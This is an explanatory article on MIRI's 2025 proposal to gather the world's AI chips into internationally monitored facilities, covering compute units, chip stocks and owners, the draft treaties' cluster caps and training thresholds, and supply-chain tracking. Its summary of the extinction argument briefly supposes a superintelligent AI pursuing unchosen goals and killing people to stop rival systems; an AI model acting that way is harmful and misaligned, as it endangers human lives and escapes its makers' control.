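# Gathering and monitoring the world's AI chips: MIRI's 2025 proposal, its rivals and its demands on industry

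## AI chips, how they are counted and who makes and owns them

An AI chip is a processor meant mainly to train or run artificial-intelligence models. The most common kind is the data-center GPU (graphics processing unit), which developed from chips for drawing computer graphics. Google designs a different kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A single high-end chip costs about as much as a car, and the leading AI companies use hundreds of thousands of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants governments to bring nearly all of this hardware under international monitoring. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued for this in a September 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some of their colleagues published a full draft agreement that November.

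The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It claims that if anyone builds such a system with anything like present methods and understanding, humanity will die out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025 draft) summarizes the reasoning. An automated process produces a modern model's behavior by adjusting hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, rather than engineers writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the model acted as it did, or set them by hand to give it a chosen goal. A system far more capable than its makers, pursuing goals they did not pick, might kill people deliberately to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Few AI researchers seem to be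 as sure of this as Yudkowsky and Soares. In a 2023 survey that the draft cites, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI outperforms humans at all tasks. The draft argues that even a 10% chance would justify a halt, since governments already act against risks hundreds of times less likely.

A worldwide halt needs something that inspectors can count, which is why MIRI focuses on chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and computing power. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to share, because one person's copy takes nothing away from another's, and a leaked method cannot be recalled. Chips are physical objects, so an owner can keep others from using them. Their speed is easy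 to measure, and only a few companies can make them. They are also hard to hide in bulk, because a large cluster needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. AI data centers drew about 29.6 gigawatts by late 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State, according to Stanford's AI Index as reported in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. Sastry and colleagues did not call for a halt or prescribe any other particular policy. They advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone and warned that some specialized systems perform impressively on far less computing power than the largest models need.

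### Training, post-training and inference

A neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights by repeating the same steps on one batch of examples after another. The computer feeds the batch to the model, measures how far the output falls from the target, works out how a small change in each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. The first long training run, usually on an enormous body of text, is called pre-training. Post-training is any further training, such as rewarding the model for solving problems correctly or showing it examples of good answers. Scher and colleagues define post-training more broadly, so that it would also include any training of a model that existed before their proposed agreement. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer questions,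 write code or carry out tasks.

Training the largest models takes many chips because one chip has neither the memory to hold such a model nor the speed to finish the work in a useful time. Developers therefore divide the model and the data among thousands of chips. After each step, the chips have to pool their corrections to the weights before they can go on, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. This is the main reason that, as Sastry and colleagues note, AI clusters tend to sit together in large data centers. Inference depends less on fast connections. One copy of a model may still need several chips with fast links between them, but copies serving different customers exchange no data and can run on different continents.

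A scheme that restricts training but permits inference depends heavily on the distinction between the two, which has become less clear. Since OpenAI's o-series of "reasoning" models, developers have also improved performance by having a trained model do more computation on each question. Scher and colleagues list this among the developments that could weaken their plan if governments wait too long to adopt it.

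### The size of a job and the speed of a machine

Two units that look almost alike run through the whole subject. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A count of FLOP gives the size of a job, as kilometers give the length of a journey. FLOP/s, with the stroke, means operations per second and gives the speed of a chip or a cluster. The two connect through time:

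time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of top speed achieved)

Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI hardware and models, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At that speed, the training would take one H100 about 16,000 years, or 100,000 H100s about 58 days. Chips never run at full speed throughout a job. At half speed, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs, the 100,000 chips would need about four months.

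A law can therefore restrict training runs, the hardware they run on, or both. The MIRI draft restricts both by setting ceilings on the FLOP in a training run and requiring any cluster faster than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that their number alone is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, based on the most widely used chip in 2023 and 2024. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FP16 operations per second, where FP16 is a format that stores each number in 16 bits. They also express this definition in terms of Total Processing Performance, a measure from American export rules that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. The H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840.

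The score multiplies speed by bit length because most AI chips work about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed in its counts, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that by 8 gives almost exactly the same score. The choice of format therefore makes no difference in most cases, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also says, and MIRI's unit can be compared with Epoch's.

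Confusing dense and sparse speeds is a worse mistake. Recent Nvidia chips can skip half of the multiplications when zeros fall in a fixed pattern among the weights, and the company's data sheets often print the doubled, "sparse" speed. For the H100, the sparse 16-bit figure equals the dense 8-bit one, so a careless reader can count one chip as two. MIRI's definition and the conversions here use dense speed.

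Nvidia's A100, from the generation before the H100, counts as about 0.32 of an H100, based on a row of Epoch AI's sales data that converts 147,645 A100s to 46,554 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell family that followed the H100, performs about 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which makes it 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives about the same figure for Google's TPUv7. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, reaches about 330 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second at its fastest, a third of an H100, but only half that in the more accurate mode that training usually requires. Three to six of these cards therefore match the rated speed of one H100. However, they have much less memory and much slower links to one another, and both matter a lot for training a large model.

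H100-equivalents measure raw speed, but inference also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, built an index for Epoch AI that accounts for all three. It estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once when a model is working through long tasks. By this index the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold by raw 8-bit speed. Nvidia's GB300 had eight times the capacity of the older H200, a far larger gap than their raw speeds suggest, according to a Russian summary of the data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). These figures are modeled, and in a check on one real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half of what the index predicted. Even allowing for that gap, a ceiling in H100-equivalents seems to be a fair measure of how fast a cluster can train but a poor measure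 of how many copies of a finished model it can run.

### From design to data center

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and, in China, Huawei design nearly all of these chips. The four American companies don't own the factories that make their processors. They send their designs, in Google's case largely through Broadcom, to contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. American rules have cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it depends mainly on Chinese factories. To print the finest patterns on a chip, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in the same package. Server makers mount the finished chips on boards with networking, power and cooling, and ship the machines to data centers. The buyers are mostly cloud companies,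 which use part of the computing themselves and rent out the rest. Several of these steps involve so few firms that governments could plausibly monitor production there, but chips already sold are spread much more widely.

### The world's stock and its owners

No government publishes a count of AI chips. The usual reference is Epoch AI's estimates, which are based on company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million of these were already running, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation. Stanford's AI Index, as reported by Business Today, gave 17.1 million for early 2026.

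Those totals are already old. The stock tripled during 2025, which would put it at 11 or 12 million H100-equivalents in the middle of that year, and Li found that it grew 2.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Together these rates suggest about 30 million by mid-2026. This is a rough extrapolation from uncertain estimates, since the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's sales data mostly span a factor of about two. The stock's growth is more certain than its size. According to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so any inventory that an agreement began with would be out of date within a year.

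Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-center fleets (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, most of it in TPUs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google, and together with xAI they probably used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Inspectors would therefore find far more of the world's chips at the five hyperscalers than at the best-known AI developers. The chips outside the hyperscalers and China would be harder to inspect because they are spread over xAI, smaller cloud companies and many buyers that Epoch AI does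 not name. If the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents, this group holds between 4 and 5 million.

American companies also build data centers abroad, so counting chips by owner does not show how they are divided among countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draws on customs records and production data, reports that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The largest data centers are distributed even more unevenly, and Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, places only three of the top 60 in China.

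China's total is the least certain of these numbers, and it may be the most important for an agreement that Washington and Beijing would lead. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, or a little more than a million H100-equivalents. That count excludes smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates about 2.8 million. A second estimate, based on how much computing China's AI models need, is nearly the same. The match is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

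## What MIRI proposes to do with the world's AI chips

In the last chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that governments gather the computing power that could train or run more capable AI into places where observers from several countries can watch it. Holding more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without such monitoring would be illegal. On the book's website, they admit that a few people with interesting projects would have to make do with less hardware than they could afford, though not many people can afford nine H100s, which together cost at least $270,000 at the time. They argue for a low limit without claiming that the ninth chip is dangerous. A limit set too low, they say, would slow those few people down, but one set too high would kill everyone, so nobody should try to find out exactly how large a data center can safely be.

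The argument depends on nobody knowing where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit computing power instead. But the same reasoning also supports a limit of four chips rather than eight, or one rather than four. The only reasons not to set the limit lower are the burden on ordinary owners and the difficulty of enforcement, and both affected the number MIRI chose.

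Observers have to come from several countries because no government could stop the race alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues accept that a worldwide halt would give up useful AI capabilities and America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the risk of continuing the race.

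Two draft treaties turn the idea into rules: *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues in MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Both would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold in the November text) and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs above 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, before starting them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the Strict Threshold to train, and Grok 4 took roughly 500 times. The rules on chips, nearly the same in both drafts, are mainly meant to let inspectors check whether anyone is exceeding these limits.

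### What counts as a covered chip cluster

Article II defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or they are networked to work on a job together.

Internet connections outside data centers are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so two hobbyists in different cities don't form a cluster just by being online. But if they pool their machines for one training run, the pool counts as a cluster at any connection speed. The drafts don't define "the same place" precisely, but one of their examples of a covered cluster is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. Read literally, that example would cover a building where three unrelated laboratories each own one server, even though none owns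 a cluster. An annex to the treaty would have to settle such cases.

The other examples are much larger. They include Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 (a cabinet of 72 Blackwell chips), a group of 32 Google TPUv6e chips, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, and every supercomputer. A supercomputer used for weather forecasts would therefore need monitoring too. Scher and colleagues explain that no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they go by speed. Any hardware above the limit would count if its owner could set it up to train or run AI.

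The cap is set by computing speed, so it takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it. Two standard servers with eight H100s each come to exactly 16 H100-equivalents. One B200 is worth about 2.3, so seven come to 15.9 and eight to 18.2. Nvidia also sells the B200 in servers of eight, so a company with a single such server would own a covered cluster. The drafts' examples, which use three H100 servers, barely show this. MIRI defends the cap by pointing out that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that few individuals own so much hardware. That defense weakens as the price of a given computing speed falls. Both drafts would restrict research into faster chips, which should slow these changes, but the B200 is already on the market.

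The wording also leaves a small gap at exactly 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster is covered if it is *above* 16, while Article V exempts holdings of *less than* 16. H100s come in servers of eight, so the owner of two servers has exactly 16 chips and falls under neither rule. The gap therefore matters more than it would at another number, though changing one word could fix it.

### Declaring, registering and moving the chips

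Article V gives each country 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find all its covered clusters, list them and move them into declared facilities. By the same deadline, the country has to submit a register giving the location, type and number of the chips, the links between the chips, and their serial numbers where available. In the November agreement, the register goes to the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate monitoring.

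Countries would have to update the register at least every 90 days. If the world's stock of computing power keeps growing as fast as it did in the year to mid-2026, it will rise by about a quarter between updates. Each update would therefore take substantial work unless the agreement also slowed chip production.

Inspectors need to be able to reach every cluster, and one suggested standard is that a team can get there within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A country must not spread its chips over so many sites that nobody can monitor them all, and it must consolidate them further if the Technical Body asks. It should also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, because mixed facilities are harder to check. Scher and colleagues admit that this separation isn't strictly necessary and that its inconvenience might outweigh the benefit.

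The government would have to give at least 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips within a country or across a border. The book's draft would let the move go ahead once inspectors have had the chance to watch, while the November agreement would require the Technical Body to approve it first. Both drafts make an exception for emergencies.

Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until inspectors had overseen their destruction and issued a certificate. Owners would need permission to sell parts from them. Without these rules, a data center could report a thousand chips as faulty, and someone could repair them and use them elsewhere.

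Holdings below the cap can stay where they are, but owners may not network them into a larger cluster, move them between sites to confuse inspectors, or use them for prohibited training. Countries may not split a covered cluster to bring the pieces below the cap. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, which Scher and colleagues take to mean monitoring sales of more than one H100-equivalent. They decided against registering every loose chip because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once the clusters are registered, and they hope whistleblowers will report anyone who assembles a new cluster. Under a separate article, newly made chips would be tracked from the factory to a declared facility.

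Scher and colleagues find precedents for most of this. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed their large warships and told one another when they replaced them. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons. Countries have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. These examples show that rival governments will accept declarations and inspections. They are weaker evidence that inspectors could find every cluster, since an eight-chip server is far easier to hide than a battleship. Scher and colleagues similarly concede that precedent shows a plan can be carried out, not that it will work.

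### Who keeps the chips and where they go

Neither draft requires governments to own the gathered chips. A company could keep its data center and chips if it let inspectors in and used the chips for permitted work, such as running existing models.

A cluster's treatment depends mostly on its size. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay in place if their operators can add the required security and monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of secure facilities, and their owners would use them over the network. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, because cloud customers already work this way. They give no separate rule for clusters between 1,000 and 10,000. Presumably these would stay if inspectors could secure them, since the general rule is that chips have to leave any facility that can't be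 made secure.

Moving the smaller clusters may take longer than finding them. The receiving data centers need space, power and cooling, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some countries might have to build more capacity first. They recommend starting that construction before the agreement begins, since the 120-day deadline looks optimistic otherwise.

Governments could compensate owners in several ways. A government might buy the chips and place them in a monitored facility, or offer owners something, such as subsidized electricity, for keeping their chips there. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price to make sure they are destroyed. In the United States, a compulsory program might rely on the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Scher and colleagues don't estimate the total bill. They also don't discuss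 whether a company that keeps its chips but may no longer train large models with them could claim compensation for the lost value. For a leading AI developer, that loss might be far greater than the cost of moving a few servers.

### A gamer, a university lab and a large data center

A gamer with one RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100-equivalent, or 2% of the cap. The gamer would have nothing to declare, and the card is too slow for even its sale to attract attention. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, similarly puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware. But the drafts count hardware designed for other purposes if someone could effectively repurpose it for AI, so a gaming café or an animation studio would reach the cap with about 48 of these cards at their fastest rating. The gamer would also have to obey the research ban, which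 in the book's draft covers training methods designed for consumer hardware.

A university lab with 24 H100s matches the drafts' example of three eight-chip servers. Its cluster is somewhat larger than the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI describes as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab. The lab would have to report the cluster, and it couldn't avoid the rules by putting one server in another building. The servers, which cost around $750,000 at 2025 prices, would go to a monitored facility unless the government bought them. The researchers would then log in remotely. They could still run existing models and do small training runs, but a run that kept all 24 chips busy for about five days would reach the Monitored Threshold and need approval.

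The lab's servers might also not be moved for a long time. Article V sets a 120-day deadline for moving every covered cluster, but Scher and colleagues, in their appendix on locating chips, allow two years to find all the clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A lab that reported its servers promptly could therefore lose them well before a less honest lab did.

A data center with 100,000 H100s has 6,250 times the capacity that anyone may hold unmonitored, and under MIRI's assumptions it could reach the Strict Threshold in about three hours. It would probably still stay in place under the same owner. Inspectors would arrive on the first day to make sure that no chips left the site, and the operator could go on serving customers with existing models in the meantime. The operator would have to list all 100,000 chips, give notice before moving any of them and keep every failed chip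 until inspectors could oversee its destruction. It would also be banned from training new frontier models, which would be its most serious loss.

The university lab thus has to move its hardware, while the data center, which could do far more harm, can leave its own in place. This is defensible if the aim is to limit the number of places inspectors have to visit. One team can watch 100,000 chips in a single building, but the same number in labs like this one would be spread over more than 4,000 sites.

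### Why MIRI wants old chips found as well as new ones

Scher and colleagues want to track the chips already sold as well as new ones, because they argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Tracking only new chips might be easier, since there are few factories, and at the present rate of growth new chips would soon outnumber the old. But if 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 escaped monitoring, that would leave 200,000, enough to repeat a training run as large as Grok 4's in about a month at half speed in 8-bit arithmetic. They could still do so if the world's total later grew tenfold.

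This is a strong argument, although it depends on who has the missing chips. If 10,000 small owners each have 20, the danger is much smaller than if one government has them all. The search therefore has to account for enough chips overall and also rule out large hidden concentrations, especially in the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues don't think that governments could rely on owners to declare their chips. Some would refuse. More importantly, the United States and China would suspect each other of hiding chips, and that suspicion alone could undermine the agreement. Nor do they think that software could solve the problem remotely. Nvidia or another maker might release an update that made chips report their location, but an owner who wanted to hide chips could choose not to install it.

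MIRI proposes gathering AI chips into known facilities because today's chips lack security features that could withstand an owner backed by a government. It considers this the only feasible option at present, short of destroying the existing stock. Inspectors can't yet trust a chip's remote reports about its work, so they have to visit in person, which is possible only if there aren't too many sites. At these facilities, they can check what the chips are doing, or confirm that they are switched off if checking proves impossible. Governments could also disable the chips more easily if a country broke the agreement.

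Scher and colleagues present this as a judgment about current technology. They expect, based on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues, that chips with sufficiently secure controls would take another two to five years to develop, and more time to install. Governments might then be able to monitor chips without gathering them. The case for consolidation is therefore strongest for an agreement signed soon, and weaker if secure chips are ready before governments are willing to sign.

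Scher and colleagues propose to monitor the chips rather than take the more drastic step of destroying them. Destruction would give other countries much more time to respond if one broke the agreement, because that country would first have to rebuild its chip industry. But it would also end the use of today's models, which Scher and colleagues want to preserve. They believe that governments can track chips and verify their use well enough to make destruction unnecessary.

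### From eight chips to 16

The book suggests a limit of eight chips, which it calls clearly safe, but its online draft treaty sets the limit at 16. A footnote to the treaty acknowledges the difference, says that 16 is likely to be safe "for some time yet", and leaves later adjustments to the treaty's institutions.

Scher and colleagues explain their cap of 16 H100s more fully, though they don't compare it directly with the book's number. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach the Monitored Threshold and two years to reach the Strict Threshold, so the cap fits the limits on training. Very few hobbyists own that much hardware. A lower cap would also be harder to enforce. Data centers with 10,000 chips should be fairly easy to find, but finding those with 1,000 is uncertain, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult. They expect even 16 to be challenging and say they chose it partly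 because lower limits are increasingly infeasible. They add that the Technical Body might have to reduce it to eight.

Yudkowsky and Soares appear to have chosen eight chips because they are confident that number is harmless, while 16 is closer to the smallest number that governments could hope to police. The book's reasoning about lopsided risks would favor eight, but an unenforceable limit of eight may offer less protection than an enforceable limit of 16. Doubling the limit also makes less difference than it might seem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 would let developers reach a given capability seven or eight months sooner than a limit of eight.

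The cap has now stayed at 16 for longer than that. MIRI's May 2026 summary repeats it, along with the thresholds of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. When Scher and colleagues published their paper in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference in July 2026, they changed the wording slightly but kept the cap and the main training thresholds. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because they had designed the limits with some room for better algorithms. But the estimate they cite implies that the cap would need regular cuts unless the research ban worked.

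### How the two drafts differ

The two drafts have almost identical rules for covered clusters but very different bodies to administer them. The book's draft gives the job to an International Superintelligence Agency modeled on existing United Nations institutions, while the November agreement puts the United States and China in charge.

| | Book's draft treaty | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
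| Governing council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China at first, with room for others |
| Decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus, with a veto for each member over the Technical Body |
| Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The agency reviews them; 30 days without a reply means approval | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
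| Information about declared runs | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | The Technical Body shares it with the United States and China |
| Limits on chip production | None | The council may limit annual production |
| Remote shut-off | No provision | One of the permitted verification methods |
| Short-notice inspections of suspected sites | A majority of the council must agree | All council members must agree |

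Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council reflects where the power over AI lies and can change the rules quickly. In the book's draft, every party has a vote in a general conference that sets policy and elects ten of the council's members. Under the November agreement, countries outside the council would have little formal say. The council has to explain its proposed amendments to them but does not need their consent. A country with important AI companies of its own might find that hard to accept.

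The consensus rule also lets either of the council's two initial members block a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. The book's draft gives no single country such a veto. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each government's intelligence services, and they would require the Technical Body to tell both governments everything it learns. American officials might then become convinced that a Chinese site was breaking the rules but be unable to send inspectors there, and Chinese officials could face the same problem with an American site. Either country could still make its accusation and, as a last resort, act against the site.

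The November agreement has stricter rules for approving training runs than the book's draft. Under the draft, a developer may start if the agency hasn't answered within 30 days, although the agency can extend its review as often as it likes. Under the November agreement, a Chinese official at an American site, or an American official at a Chinese one, must consent before the run begins. Developers may use only methods on an approved list. Either government could therefore stop a modest academic project in the other's country, but the agreement would provide better evidence that a declared run is what its owner claims.

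The limit on production is meant to prevent stockpiling. If factories made far more chips than permitted uses required, a country that left the agreement could build a superintelligence sooner. The council could allow only enough production to replace old chips and support modest growth in approved uses, which would greatly affect chipmakers.

Remote shut-off may give the council little power over the United States and China. The November text allows for devices that would let the council disable chips when it can't verify compliance, but the council decides by consensus, so each of the two countries would have to agree to a shut-off of its own chips. The devices would be easier to use against other countries. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which the United States and China could each permanently shut off the other's clusters, but they left it out of the draft to keep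 deterrence measures to a minimum.

### The route to adoption

The drafts also differ on gradual steps. The introduction to the book's draft treaty acknowledges that governments might prefer to begin with measures that only keep a later halt possible, but advises against this, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to act early, but they describe a staged route that begins with steps governments might take today. They call this route hypothetical and don't recommend it. MIRI is similarly cautious in its May 2026 summary, where it says it doesn't expect countries to adopt the full agreement without intermediate steps.

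The first step is a joint declaration in which the American and Chinese heads of state would rule out certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Each country would start tracking its own chips and make limited declarations about them, while researchers worked on ways to verify how chips are used.

In the next stage, senior officials would set up secure communication channels and exchange confidential annual reports on the most consequential AI systems, the hardware behind them, and the locations and capacities of data centers. Each government would warn the other before a major training run. The governments would then negotiate binding limits and jointly test the verification methods. The full agreement, with its 120-day deadline for gathering the chips, would take effect only after these steps. The final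 stages would use the time gained to solve the problems of superintelligence and, if that succeeded, eventually to build it safely.

The order suits two countries that don't trust each other, because each learns something about the other's hardware before either has to give anything up. But it takes time, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay lets more chips spread and gives governments a chance to build secret facilities. They therefore list measures that need no treaty, such as tracking chips at home, telling other governments where the large data centers are, and not building secret ones.

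The United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026, which would fit the early part of this route. Talks help build the contacts the route requires, but they don't by themselves oblige either government to count its chips, reveal a data center or limit a training run. Exchanging data center locations and capacities would be a clearer step toward MIRI's agreement, since inspectors would later need that information to check the first register.

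## What chipmakers and their suppliers would have to do

Gathering today's chips would achieve little if factories kept selling new ones to unmonitored buyers. In the year to mid-2026, the industry added about one and a half times the AI computing power that existed at the start of that year. Article VI, which is nearly the same in both draft treaties, therefore extends monitoring to the factories. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility. They would also monitor the main inputs to production so that nobody could secretly build a second supply chain.

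The article lists the stages to monitor: making high-bandwidth memory (HBM), making the processors, testing, packaging and assembly. It leaves the methods to annexes that neither draft includes. Nuclear inspectors compare the material entering a plant with the material leaving it and investigate any difference. Chip inspectors could do the same with memory, processors and servers.

### From the memory plant to the data center

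Scher and colleagues suggest that monitoring could start with HBM stacks. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would have to report how many stacks they finished and which packaging plant received them. These figures would help reveal missing AI chips, because each chip model needs a fixed number of stacks. Nvidia's B200 uses eight, so 80,000 missing stacks would be enough for 10,000 B200s, or about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

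Factories make processors on silicon wafers. A standard wafer has room for roughly 60 processors the size of the one in an H100, some of which will be faulty, so a third of a wafer could hold enough for the whole unmonitored allowance of 16. Inspectors at TSMC, and at the Chinese factories that supply Huawei, would need to know how many wafers entered production, whose designs were on them and how many working processors came out. Nvidia and AMD have no such factories, so they would probably have to share their orders, which inspectors could check against the factories' output, and enough about their designs for inspectors to recognize each product.

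Packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC does much of this work itself, and specialist companies such as ASE and Amkor do some of the rest. Packaging is a convenient stage for a check because the number of finished chips should match the number of processors and memory stacks that went in. Once a chip has a serial number, inspectors can also track it individually instead of counting batches.

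Some chips always fail testing, so the easiest way for a dishonest manufacturer to explain missing chips would be to report good ones as scrap. If Article V's rule on broken chips also applies inside factories, chipmakers would have to store their rejects and have inspectors certify the destruction of each batch. Inspectors would also need the test results to tell whether a sudden rise in failures was genuine.

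Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro would have to record which chips went into which machine and how the machines connect, because countries must report the chips and their links in the register. The seller would record the buyer and the delivery address. The data center would confirm that chips with the same serial numbers had arrived and add them to the register.

Article V requires 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, which on a plain reading includes new ones. A server that went from Taiwan to an assembly plant in Mexico and then to Texas might need separate notice and approval for each leg. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-center products in the quarter to October 25, 2026, or more than $16 billion worth every two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The notice period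 need not delay all of these shipments, because a company could file while the chips were still in the factory, but it would have to settle each chip's destination earlier than it might like.

Inspectors would also monitor the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that ASML sells to chipmakers, because an unreported factory for advanced processors would need them. ASML would presumably have to report where each machine went and any later move it learned of. Tracking the machines would be one of the easier parts of the scheme, because each is about the size of a bus and depends on ASML for parts and servicing.

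### How far a narrow supply chain reduces the burden

MIRI argues that all this is manageable mainly because so few companies are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. They add that most AI chips are made with versions of its five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants can run. The lithography machines and HBM also come from very few companies.

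They also say that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. That overstates Nvidia's share, since Google's fleet, which is mostly TPUs, makes up about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. The mistake hardly affects their argument because TSMC makes most of the TPUs too. A more serious problem is that the number of plants will change as companies adopt newer processes and build factories in more countries.

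The closest precedent Scher and colleagues cite is the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain missile plants around the clock for up to 13 years, weighing and sometimes X-raying any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Scher and colleagues concede that chips are harder to monitor, because an inspector can't easily tell from the outside what a chip does. Chips are also much smaller. A standard carrying case holds 25 wafers, with room for about 1,500 H100-size processors, so watching the gates would not be enough. A thief would still need high-bandwidth memory and a packaging line to turn the wafers into usable chips, which is a good reason to monitor several stages of production instead of one.

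Where tracking isn't feasible or isn't yet in place, AI chip production would have to stop until the Coalition Technical Body declared the monitoring acceptable. Article VI has no grace period like the 120 days in Article V. If the agreement took effect before inspectors were ready, TSMC would have to stop making AI chips on the first day. Each week of delay would eventually hold back about $8 billion of Nvidia's data-center sales at the October 2026 rate, so chipmakers would have a strong reason to let inspectors in early.

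Scher and colleagues also consider banning all production of AI chips if monitoring proves infeasible. A ban would leave fewer chips to divert, but the world would lose the benefits of using them. Inspectors would still have to check that factories were making only other kinds of chip.

### Which chips inspectors would track

The factories that make AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell the two apart, because current AI chips have a lot of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and special circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in training and running a model. They therefore expect little effect on the rest of the chip industry.

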